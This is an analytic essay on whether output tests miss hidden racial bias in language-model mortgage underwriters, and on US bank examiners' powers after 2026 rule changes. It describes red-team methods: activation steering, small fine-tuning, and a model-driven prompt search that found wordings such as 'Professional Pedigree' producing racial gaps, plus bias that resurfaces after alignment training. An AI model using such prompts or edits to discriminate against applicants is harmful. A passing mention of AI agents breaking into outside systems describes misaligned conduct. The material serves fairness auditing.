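- **Vendors.** Reliance on outside models, or on models that a supplier continuously updates, is a further reason to adapt the model risk work. The OCC places vendor risk in the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that controls keep working.

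In the component on data, the OCC comes close to the Gemma findings by suggesting that a bank consider the new data that an AI system creates. Its examples include embeddings, which represent pieces of text as lists of numbers, much as hidden states do. An examiner could use this to ask what a model's internal numbers reveal about race. But the component is mainly about the quality, access and retention of data, and a model normally discards its hidden states once it has answered, so it would be a stretch to read the component as a call for representational audits.

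The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess their own AI. It can shape an examiner's questions, but a bank cannot look up which answers would be good enough. Supporters of existing supervision would see this as a strength, since the examiner can fit the questions to the bank. But two examiners could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

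### Harker's argument and the state playbook

Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI. Patrick Harker is a Wharton professor who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, and his article appeared about six weeks before the OCC framework.

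Examiners have been able to ask about AI without new rules. By June 2026, they were already asking in routine examinations about its use in higher-risk areas such as lending, and about vendors, the protection of client data and controls such as "kill switches", according to The Daily Record (2026). From such questions, an examiner would probably learn that a bank uses a language model to underwrite loans. But the examiner would not learn of a vulnerability inside the model without also asking how the bank had tested it, and knowing that equal approval rates might not rule one out.

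State supervisors have given their examiners more specific help. In September 2026 their national organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published a playbook for inspecting AI. It contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risk, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 of these banks, which together hold about $8.38 trillion, a third of the industry's assets. With that total, at most about 280 of them could hold $30 billion or more each, so more than nine in ten must fall below the threshold in the federal guidance. The playbook may be more useful for these smaller banks than either federal document, since the OCC does not supervise them. It is also optional, and its usefulness against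 hidden bias would depend on whether examiners used it to ask about changes to the prompt or the model as well as about current decisions.

### If a bank's own staff found the vulnerability

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses an open-weight language model to decide mortgage applications. Its validation team repeats the experiment on this model and finds that, as in Gemma, approval rates are equal but steering can make them unequal. The team reports the finding in a memo.

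The bank is large enough for the 2026 guidance, but the footnote excludes its model. The memo therefore belongs in a validation under that guidance only if the bank has chosen to put generative AI through the same process, as Meghji recommends. Otherwise, the bank's own AI policy determines how the memo is handled. One bank might open a formal finding with an owner and a deadline, while another might file the memo as research. Both could say they had followed their own governance, as the agencies asked.

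An OCC examiner who came across the memo could connect it to several parts of the framework. The bank may record what the model is not designed to do and which circumstances call for human review or suspension. It may also reassess the model after a material change. The memo would be a good reason to treat a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning as a material change and to repeat the matched-pair test each time.

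Other parts would accommodate the finding less easily. The model's risk class would probably stay the same, because a wrongful denial was already considered serious. If the finding is right, such a denial may be easier to cause than the bank thought, but it would do no more harm to the applicant. Classifying models by the consequences of their errors can therefore lead to a thorough review of a language model underwriter, but what the review finds may not change the model's class. The finding might also be hard to fit into the bank's internal reports. Morrison Foerster lists types of content for these reports, including incidents, control exceptions, customer remediation and assurance results. Only assurance results seem to fit, since no applicant has yet received a different decision because of race.

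The compliance department should get a copy of the memo, because it gives reason to doubt that the bank's usual test would detect a future breach. The legal duty not to discriminate has not changed, but the memo contains no unequal decision that the duty could apply to.

Supporters of existing supervision are right that the finding could reach people with the authority to act on it, but they offer less guidance on what those people should conclude from it. The OCC leaves that to the examiner's judgement. One examiner might reasonably see the steering result as a warning, and another might see it as an artefact of an extreme test.

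All of this also assumes that the memo exists. The general principles would not have required the staff to try steering, and they could try it only because they had the model's parameters. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expect a bank to develop an understanding of any vendor model the guidance covers. If the bank could only send inputs to a vendor's language model and see its outputs, the same staff could run the matched-pair test, find equal approval rates and have nothing to report.

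## The view that tests must look inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that output tests are not enough, and that lenders and regulators should also examine a model's hidden states. Other researchers studying lending, hiring and gender stereotypes have argued much the same. They have fairly good evidence that a bias can survive inside a model whose answers look fair, but it is much less certain that anyone can yet measure how dangerous such a bias is.

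### The proposal for two layers of testing

Under the proposal, a vendor would add a steering test to the usual output audit. The tester would measure difference vectors for traits such as race, gender and age, then add them to the model's hidden states at the layers where its decisions are sensitive. Regulators could require the vendor to show that this does not systematically change the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann also want regulators to require a model to stay fair under hostile prompts and after fine-tuning or updates to its architecture.

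The draft sets no pass mark for the steering test. Gemma would fail at a steering strength of 40 but might pass at 5, the lowest strength in the experiment. Llama would be hard to grade because it largely stopped giving decisions when steered. A regulator would have to choose the steering strength, the layers to steer, and the share of changed decisions that counts as a failure. Any of these choices could determine whether a vendor passes.

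The robustness requirements are easier to turn into a procedure. A bank could rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, repeat the matched-pair test and compare the approval rates. It would not need a theory of what the hidden states mean.

### Bias that survives training

The case for looking inside depends on whether training removes a bias or only stops the model from expressing it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, studied this in three open-weight models. They gave each model openings such as "My friend is a nurse", collected 60 continuations per occupation, and had a larger model label each one as female, male or neutral. They scored each occupation like this:

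bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

A score of 1 means every continuation described a woman, and −1 means every continuation described a man. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.90 for electricians. The researchers then fine-tuned it on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, and the score moved to −0.17. A tester who looked only at these outputs would call the fine-tuning a success.

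The model's hidden states had changed much less. The researchers had derived a gender direction from word pairs such as "woman" and "man" and measured how far each occupation's hidden state lay along it. After fine-tuning, the occupations were spread slightly less widely along this direction, but still more widely than along random directions. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, the old bias returned and was at least as strong as before.

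They also tested whether the model used the gender direction, by removing it:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is a hidden state, v is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. If h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), h · v would be 3 and h′ would be (0, 4), with the gender component removed and the rest unchanged. The overall polarisation score for occupations runs from 0 to 1. Removing the direction cut this score from 0.44 to 0.08 in the original Llama, and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model with the 1950s instruction.

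Removal is in some ways better evidence than steering, because it takes out a signal at its natural strength without amplifying anything. The 1950s instruction is weaker evidence of danger, since it is an open request for old-fashioned gender roles and a model could comply simply because it has learned some history. The result for bedtime stories is more worrying, because nobody had asked for stereotypes and fine-tuning did not reduce the bias, even though it had worked on the short openings.

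Tripathy and Buckmann did not try removing the racial difference vector on the prompts that made Gemma discriminate. If removing it closed most of the 27.6-point gap that one of those prompts produced, that result would link the hidden difference to unequal decisions much more directly than steering does.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that process images. The models internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but often answered "male" when they had to choose a gender for a worker whose picture left it unclear. The opposite mismatch never occurred. The pattern existed before instruction tuning, which amplified it. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that instruction tuning caused the one-sided steering effect in Gemma, and this finding is a reason to suspect the earlier training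 as well. *Silenced Biases* introduces a benchmark that uses steering to make models refuse less often and so reveal preferences that their safety training conceals.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a study of racial stereotypes, complicates this view because it found that more racial information inside a model can mean less bias. The study compared Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning, using 9,232 prompts. In some, the model had to say directly whether it agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In others, it had to pair the words itself. Tuning cut biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But in the pairing task, where an unbiased model would score about 50 per cent, tuning raised biased answers from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

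The researchers traced this to how the tuned model processed the words "black" and "white". In a smaller Llama 3 model, they found that tuning had made the hidden states for these words reflect colours more than races when the context was ambiguous. When they replaced those hidden states with ones from a prompt plainly about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial reduced the figure to 42.4 per cent. They argue that a model's safety training takes effect only if the model detects that race is involved.

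Word association differs greatly from mortgage underwriting. Names also signal race fairly clearly, and when Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, biased pairings by the tuned 70B model dropped to 38.5 per cent. Gemma's equal treatment of names may therefore depend on detecting the race they signal. Subtler signals might not trigger the same safeguard. That would be consistent with the larger gaps Agarwal and colleagues found when the signal was a neighbourhood, although their audit does not confirm this explanation. A regulator that rewarded vendors for a short racial difference vector might favour models that fail to detect race when detecting it would have prevented a biased answer.

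### Correcting a bias from the inside

If racial information inside a model affects its decisions, editing that information should change them. Cook, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and Kazinnik, of Stanford, tested this on mortgages in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025). They simulated 197 applications resembling real ones from a Federal Reserve district and asked five open-weight models what interest rate to offer, describing each applicant once as white and once as Black. With full financial details in the prompt, every model charged Black applicants more, by an average of 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A 2022 study of real loans that they cite found a gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar details.

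To follow race through the layers, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. They recorded the hidden states for both and extracted the main direction in which the pairs differed. They used this direction to score how strongly any text activated the idea of race at each layer. In Mistral, the smallest of the five models, race registered mostly in the last few layers when the model had to approve or deny a loan. When it had to set an interest rate, race also registered in the early layers.

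They then replaced the stated race with the name of the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The score peaked at the university's name. Looking inside a model could therefore show a bank that a seemingly neutral detail in its application form works as a signal of race.

Finally, they added a multiple of the race direction to the hidden states of one group's applications, to bring the two groups' interest rates closer together. They call this a control vector. Across all models and prompts, it reduced the average size of the gap by about a third. The results varied widely between models, as the figures for prompts with full financial details and a stated race show:

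| Model | Average gap before (basis points) | Average gap after (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 |

(These averages ignore which group paid more, so they can differ from the average extra charge to Black applicants.)

The reported reductions are probably somewhat overstated. Cook and Kazinnik tried 21 strengths for the vector and kept whichever gave the smallest gap on the same applications they used to report results. Because zero was one of the strengths, this procedure could not make the average gap bigger, and they describe no check on fresh applications. The method would also be hard for a lender to use in practice. It alters only one group's applications, so the lender would need to know each applicant's race and process the two groups differently,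 which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

Cook and Kazinnik want regulators' fair-lending audits to include tools that probe a model's internal logic. But all five of their models had gaps that were visible in their outputs, so an ordinary matched-pair test would have caught them. Their study is stronger evidence for using these tools to help diagnose and repair a model that has failed an output test than for using them to catch a model that has passed one.

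*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closer to that second case. The researchers asked models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. With the simple prompts used in earlier studies, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. This produced gaps of up to 12 points, which consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

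Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states at every layer, resetting each one's position along a race direction and a gender direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. They had derived the directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés, so it is harder to object that they tuned the method on the test itself.

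One of their models was Gemma-3-12B, the size that Tripathy and Buckmann studied. This is good evidence that the model's racial information can affect its decisions without anyone amplifying it, at least in hiring. But the real gaps favoured Black candidates, whereas steering Gemma towards the Black-name average led it to deny mortgages. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the tasks are different. Still, an employer that relied on the steering result to predict hiring decisions would have wrongly expected the model to disadvantage Black candidates.

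The edit also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent, the largest drop among the four models. Although the repair changed the model's internals, Karvonen and Marks found the problem by writing more realistic prompts and counting the decisions, which a bank could do without access to the parameters.

Internal methods can be as sensitive to the wording of a prompt as output tests are. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for the part of the hidden state that represented race in Gemma 2B, a small model that favoured White and Asian applicants in simulated university admissions and hiring. Replacing that part with its average across applicants cut the bias by 57 per cent in admissions and 38 per cent in hiring. But when they rewrote the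 admissions prompt as a bulleted list, the same replacement made the acceptance rate fall from 41 per cent to under 4 per cent. A bank that examined its model's hidden states under one prompt template would have to examine them again after changing the template.

### Whether such a hard push says anything about ordinary use

The studies that remove or reset a signal work at roughly its natural strength. The steering in the Gemma experiment was far stronger, reaching about 40 per cent of the size of the hidden state.

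Steering at a strength of 1 does roughly what changing the name already does, and in the matched-pair test, changing the name made almost no difference. Tripathy and Buckmann tried no strengths between 0 and 5. The matched-pair result is therefore the better guide to ordinary use of the deployed model, and the steering result adds little to it.

A defender of steering could call it a stress test. Supervisors test banks' capital against recessions much worse than the ones they expect, and learn from the banks that fail. But a severe recession is a recognisable event, and it is less clear what would multiply a racial signal by 40 in a loan department. A badly worded prompt might, and Tripathy and Buckmann could check by measuring the difference vector again under the four prompts from their search. If the vector grew or shifted towards the layers that respond to steering, the stress test would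 have a plausible real-world counterpart.

Steering this strong may also damage the model. As a control, Nguyen and Tan deleted a random part of Gemma 2B's hidden state (500 of 2,048 dimensions) that had no particular connection to race. The model then rejected every applicant in both admissions and hiring, so damaging it seems to produce rejections. Tripathy and Buckmann found that steering turned approvals into denials and hardly ever the reverse, which is also what one would expect if steering damaged Gemma in a similar way.

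Gemma 3 may be especially fragile. Karvonen and Marks found that deleting the race and gender directions outright worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral but severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, possibly because Gemma 3's hidden states are unusually large. They switched to the gentler midpoint method partly because of this damage.

Subtracting the difference vector would give the best evidence against the explanation that adding it merely damages the model, because both changes move the hidden state exactly as far. But the draft leaves the result for approved Black-name applications unclear, and even a clear result would show only that the vector's direction matters, not that race is the reason.

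### Vector length and missing controls

In the cross-layer test, the late-layer vectors flipped decisions at lower strengths than layer 24's own vector, but they are also longer. The layer-46 vector flipped every approval at a strength of 10, while layer 24's vector flipped almost all of them at a strength of 40. If the layer-46 vector were four times as long, both would give a push of the same size, and its extra length could explain the whole difference.

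Length cannot explain everything, because direction must matter too. In a space of 3,840 dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to any other, so a late-layer vector of pure noise would have had very little in common with the vector that works at layer 24. The cross-layer test is therefore reasonable evidence that the late layers retain something relevant to the decision, unless a random vector of the same length would have produced the same denials. Tripathy and Buckmann do not describe testing random vectors or scaling the vectors to equal length.

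The within-race placebo vectors were not matched for length either, and being shorter, they gave a weaker push. They were shorter because the differences between names from the same group largely cancel out in the average. The longer cross-race vector therefore does reflect something that the Black names share and the White names lack, but this doesn't show that the shared content causes the denials.

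Matching for length may not be a strict enough control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts. They therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's output on neutral text by a fixed amount before comparing their effects. In their example, a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts, had a bigger effect on average than all 320 of their random directions.

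The vector failed a harder control. Luo and colleagues rebuilt it 320 times from the same pairs of examples, each time randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these scrambled vectors had a bigger effect than the real one, which was enough to fail the strict threshold they had set in advance. However, all four happened to point in much the same direction as the real vector, so the failure does not prove that the original effect was spurious. An equivalent control for Gemma would take little extra work: randomly swap the Black and White labels within the 1,500 pairs and rebuild the difference vector.

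Research on steering other behaviours also gives reason for caution. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average score for the intended behaviour, but between 29 and 43 per cent of individual examples moved in the opposite direction. A follow-up analysis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that steering works better when the difference within each pair points in a similar direction to the average difference. Tripathy and Buckmann could calculate this agreement from the pairs they already have. High agreement would suggest that the model represents the racial difference consistently, while low agreement would suggest that the average mixes unrelated differences between names.

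Sparse autoencoders are not a ready substitute. They did not reveal a race feature in Gemma, and Tripathy and Buckmann warn that auditing such features could give a false sense of security. Nguyen and Tan cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which even simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting outperformed the internal steering methods.

### What the fine-tuning result adds

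The objections to steering do not apply to the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody added a vector to the hidden states or chose its strength. Training 5,888 numbers was enough to make Gemma biased against Black names, including names that were not in the training examples.

Training so few numbers could hardly have taught Gemma from scratch which names are typically Black. The model must already have grouped the names in some way, and the training only had to connect that group to a denial. Fine-tuning therefore confirms, without relying on steering, that the model contains usable racial information.

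The fine-tuning experiment does not show that Gemma already had a latent prejudice. A model that recognises racially typical names but associates nothing bad with them might be just as easy to train to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test for steering but describe none for fine-tuning. They could train the model to discriminate against another recognisable group of names, such as Irish names or those popular in the 1940s. If that worked equally well, the original experiment would show how easily a small amount of training can change a model, but very little about race in particular.

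If the proposed robustness requirement meant that no amount of fine-tuning could make a model discriminate, probably no capable open-weight model would pass. A more useful requirement would have testers fine-tune the model the way a bank might, then repeat the matched-pair test.

The prompt experiment needs no steering either, but its largest gaps came from instructions that a careful reader might have rejected. A second language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote and revised the prompts over seven rounds, keeping those that most lowered approvals for Black names without lowering them for White names. The prompt that produced the 27.6-point gap told the underwriter to consider the applicant's overall presentation, "including name and regional markers". The prompt that produced the 21.6-point gap asked whether the applicant's name and location fitted together. The other two prompts did not mention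 names and produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points.

The 7.8-point gap is probably the most relevant to a bank. It came from a prompt with an instruction to favour applicants with "Professional Pedigree", which a credit officer could plausibly write without thinking about race. A compliance officer might well approve the prompt, and only a new matched-pair test would reveal the problem.

### Whether an internal measurement predicts failure

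Internal tests would be very valuable to a bank if they could show which of two models with equal approval rates is more likely to become unfair after fine-tuning or a change of prompt. None of the studies described here examines whether they can.

Some research comes close to supporting this view. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that, within a single model, the occupations with the strongest internal gender associations also had the most biased continuations. After fine-tuning had muted the bias, the internal scores still matched the pattern the model had expressed before. Those scores gave good reason to expect that the bias could return, and it did. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between internal and expressed gender stereotypes in a chat version of Llama 2, and a weaker match in BERT, an older model.

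These results concern differences between occupations or stereotypes within one model, but the bank needs to compare models. Bouchouchi and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 that found only weak or inconsistent correlations between internal and expressed bias across models. They suspect this is partly because those studies used different prompts and data to measure the two kinds of bias. That is plausible, but their own work does not test it across models.

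*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, across several families of models, a steering vector tends to work better when the two sets of hidden states used to build it are more clearly separated. But predicting how well steering will work is different from predicting how a model will behave after a credit officer rewrites its instructions.

It would not be hard to test directly whether internal measurements predict which models develop racial gaps. Researchers could take 20 or so open-weight models that pass the matched-pair test and record, for each one, the length of the racial difference vector relative to the hidden states and the weakest push that flips half of its approvals. They would then run the same prompt search and the same realistic fine-tuning on every model, and check whether the models with the worst internal measurements developed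 the largest gaps. Llama would be worth including because it resisted steering, and the existing experiment doesn't show whether it would also resist a prompt about professional pedigree. The internal measurements would also need to outperform a simpler method, in which a bank runs its matched pairs under 50 reworded prompts and counts how often a gap appears.

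## The view that supervisors have lost the power to act

Even a reliable internal test would protect applicants only if somebody could make a bank act on the result. Several critics of recent US policy doubt that supervisors still can. If they are right, an examiner could agree with a validator's memo about hidden bias and still have no way to make the bank respond. The critics are mostly arguing about bank supervision in general, but their argument fits an internal vulnerability better than most problems, because the vulnerability has not yet cost the bank money or produced an unequal decision.

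### How a concern becomes an order

An examiner who finds a weakness can raise it informally with the bank's managers. A more serious concern becomes a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the board of directors, and the bank must correct it. Supervisors can go further and take enforcement actions, such as issuing cease-and-desist orders, imposing fines and, in extreme cases, ending the bank's deposit insurance.

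Under the OCC's earlier policy, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention about a practice that departed from sound risk management and had the potential to harm the bank's condition. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower standard in October 2025. Their final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC released its examiner framework. The steps now look like this:

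| Step | Grounds | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of the standard for a matter requiring attention | Nothing |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or an actual violation of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Enforcement action | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or is likely to, or a violation of law | Obey the order or pay the penalty |

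An imprudent practice is one "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation", but the agencies declined to list those standards. Financial harm means losses or other damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts, but damage to the bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances.

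The rule also weakened the informal comment, known as a supervisory observation. A bank that receives one need not write a plan or tell its board, and examiners may not track whether it makes changes. One commenter wanted examiners to be able to escalate an observation that a bank repeatedly ignored. The agencies refused because they want banks to use their own judgement about these weaknesses. An examiner can escalate only if something changes at the bank or in its environment and the problem then meets the higher standard.

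Under the rule, a bank's failure to fix a matter requiring attention is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so an enforcement action needs separate grounds. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that the rule also abolished the FDIC's separate "matters requiring board attention". According to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), the OCC revised its enforcement manual at the same time and published its manual on matters requiring attention for the first time. A bank can now check an examiner's finding against that manual.

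The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The OCC expects to issue fewer matters requiring attention, which it thinks will probably save banks more than $100 million a year.

### What an examiner could do with the memo

The national bank with $50 billion in assets is a good test of these powers. Its validators found that steering could make the model's equal decisions unequal. Suppose an OCC examiner reads their memo and wants the bank to repeat the matched-pair test whenever it changes the prompt.

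To require this on financial grounds, the examiner would have to expect material harm to the bank from a prompt that nobody has written. Suppose a bank with $5 billion in capital adopted a careless new prompt that led the model to deny 2,000 Black applicants who should have got loans, and the bank later paid them $5,000 each. The total would be $10 million, or 0.2 per cent of its capital. (These figures are invented.) Legal costs and fines could add a lot to this. The agencies also apply a lower threshold to riskier banks and may look at the harm to a single business line.

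The legal grounds are no easier to use. The agencies count the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the banking laws whose violation can justify a matter requiring attention, and they include loan applicants among the customers whose treatment matters. But the violation must be actual. A commenter objected that this would prevent examiners from issuing a matter requiring attention about an imminent violation of consumer protection law. The agencies replied that examiners could still offer a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore.

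Even an actual violation might not be enough for this examiner to act. The OCC and the FDIC do not issue matters requiring attention over federal consumer financial law at banks this large, because Congress gave that supervision to the CFPB. This division is much older than the 2026 rule. It covers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not the Fair Housing Act. The OCC could probably still act under the Fair Housing Act, which also bans racial discrimination in mortgages.

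The examiner can therefore only make an observation. The bank might well follow it, since its own staff wrote the memo and the test is cheap. If it did not, the examiner could repeat the observation at the next examination, but the bank's refusal would not be a reason to escalate.

### Guidance that examiners cannot enforce

The 2026 guidance on model risk would not help the examiner much, even if it covered language models, because the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC state in it that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) records that the FDIC repeated the point when it announced the guidance. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated a scorecard cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance.

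The sentence changes less than it seems to. Its footnote refers to regulations the agencies adopted in 2021, which already stated that guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Guidance was never law, as defenders of the agencies point out, but examiners could still use it to describe good practice when they explained why a bank's own practice was risky.

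The same footnote contains the exception for violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. When the agencies wrote it in April, no regulation defined an unsafe or unsound practice. Some courts relied on a definition that John Horne, a federal savings and loan regulator, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage to an institution. Since November, the OCC and the FDIC have required material harm that is likely, not just possible, which narrows the exception without changing the footnote's wording.

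This also limits what critics could gain by bringing generative AI back into the guidance. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, proposed doing so to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August. It argued that the exclusion leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems on their own. Ending the exclusion would give validators a common standard and examiners a useful reference, but it would not give examiners the power to require anything.

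### The critics' case

In November, Better Markets objected that the OCC's examiner framework did not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and left banks to decide how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, its director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that cannot explain a denial can call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the OCC had left out the basic principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Basil also found the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits and controls that banks set.

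Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Audits would do more about hidden bias, because a bank owes an explanation only after a denial and the model in the memo treats Black and White applicants equally. But an audit would have to test more than matched pairs on the current prompt, and someone would need the power to make the bank act on the results.

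According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism. She warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks.

As the headline indicates, the risks were largely in cybersecurity, where the new rule leaves examiners some room to act. The agencies accept that a security weakness can justify action before anyone exploits it, if the potential damage is severe and likely enough. Their example is a bank that runs unsupported operating systems, which attackers commonly exploit and can lead to expensive disruption. Hidden bias is also a weakness that has not yet done damage, but no attacker is looking for it, and most of the harm would fall on applicants rather than the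 bank. Warren's objection may therefore be stronger for lending bias than for the cyber risks that prompted it.

The letter that state attorneys general sent to Congress in September has less to do with lending. A bipartisan group of 26 called for immediate regulation of the AI industry after AI agents broke into outside systems, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, and wanted states to remain able to oversee the industry. They listed the financial system among several things that unchecked AI development could threaten. Congress could adopt all of these proposals without changing what bank examiners can require.

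State officials had criticised the limits on examiners more directly the previous December. In the New York Attorney General's *Letter in Opposition to Proposed Rule on Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2025), New York and 15 other states called active supervision a vital tool for keeping financial markets stable. Better Markets predicted in its own comment that the proposal "would destroy federal bank supervision".

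### The agencies' reply

The OCC (2026) said in announcing the rule that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The agencies cite the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks as a reason for this focus. They also reject the claim that the new standard would make examiners wait until it is too late. In their view, a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so an examiner could have issued a matter requiring attention about a bank's exposure to it.

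Supporters add that the old system gave examiners too much informal power. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that supposedly nonbinding communications "often operate as de facto mandates". The complaint is reasonable if an examiner uses such communications to impose a personal preference that no public rule supports. An examiner who asked for a steering test might be doing that, given how uncertain the evidence for steering is. Asking for a new matched-pair test after a prompt change would be much easier to defend.

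This reply works better for bank failures than for lending bias. Someone wrongly denied a mortgage may lose a house, while the bank loses only the profit on one loan. Some commenters asked the agencies to let examiners act on consumer harm even when a bank had broken no law, but the agencies said this went beyond the statutes behind the rule. They would leave such harm to consumer law. That is a fair way to divide the work once a violation has happened, but it gives examiners few ways to act before one.

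The critics' account also has a weakness, because supervisors made little use of their wider powers when they had them. The OCC's review of seven large banks led to no matters requiring attention, even though the banks' disclosures about bias testing had gaps. Such gaps are a much simpler problem than a racial signal in a model's hidden states. The new rule may therefore have removed a power that examiners would seldom have used for this purpose.

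Supervisors are also still asking questions. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, reported lawyers' advice that mortgage brokers should expect the same hard questions about AI that banks were getting. An examiner's question can prompt a bank to run a test it had not thought of, even if the examiner could not have ordered it.

### The routes that remain

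A bank still has some reason to heed a supervisory observation, because the agencies may use the information behind it to support the rating they assign. But in May 2026 the federal body that coordinates bank examinations proposed tying ratings more closely to material financial risks, which would weaken that incentive.

The OCC also has risk-management requirements for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and an examiner could ask whether a bank's controls on its language model satisfy them. But the OCC has proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. According to the Woodstock Institute's *Comment letter*, which opposes the change, this would reduce the number of banks covered from 45 to four.

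The new federal rule does not bind state agencies. Their examiners can use the questions in the CSBS playbook and pursue the answers under state law. This may matter a good deal because states supervise most US banks, though not the national bank in the example.

The most promising federal route may be the cease-and-desist order, although it is a much more severe tool than a matter requiring attention. The statute lets an agency seek an order when it has reasonable cause to believe that a bank is about to break the law, and the new rule leaves enforcement against violations of law unchanged. An agency can therefore use an order to prevent a violation, while an examiner can issue a matter requiring attention on legal grounds only after a violation has occurred.

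The memo alone would probably not justify an order, because it shows only that the model could be made to discriminate. The case would be stronger if the bank planned to introduce a prompt like "Professional Pedigree" and the bank's own matched-pair test had already shown a gap of 7.8 percentage points. The CFPB would normally take the lead under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act at a bank of this size. The CFPB would still have to show that using the prompt would be illegal, which is harder if the prompt never mentions race, particularly since the 2026 change to the effects test.

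## Whether a conceptual soundness review covers internal representations

The examiner in that example had a memo to read only because the bank's validators had looked inside the model on their own initiative. Whether validators at other banks would do the same depends partly on what their job requires. Such work fits most naturally in the review of conceptual soundness, which covers how a model reaches its answers as well as how the answers turn out.

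### Sensitivity analysis in the 2011 guidance

For fifteen years, validators worked from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to the letter SR 11-7. The agencies divided a model into three components: input, processing, which turns inputs into estimates, and reporting. They wanted banks to validate all three. A language model's hidden states are part of its processing, so in principle validation covered them.

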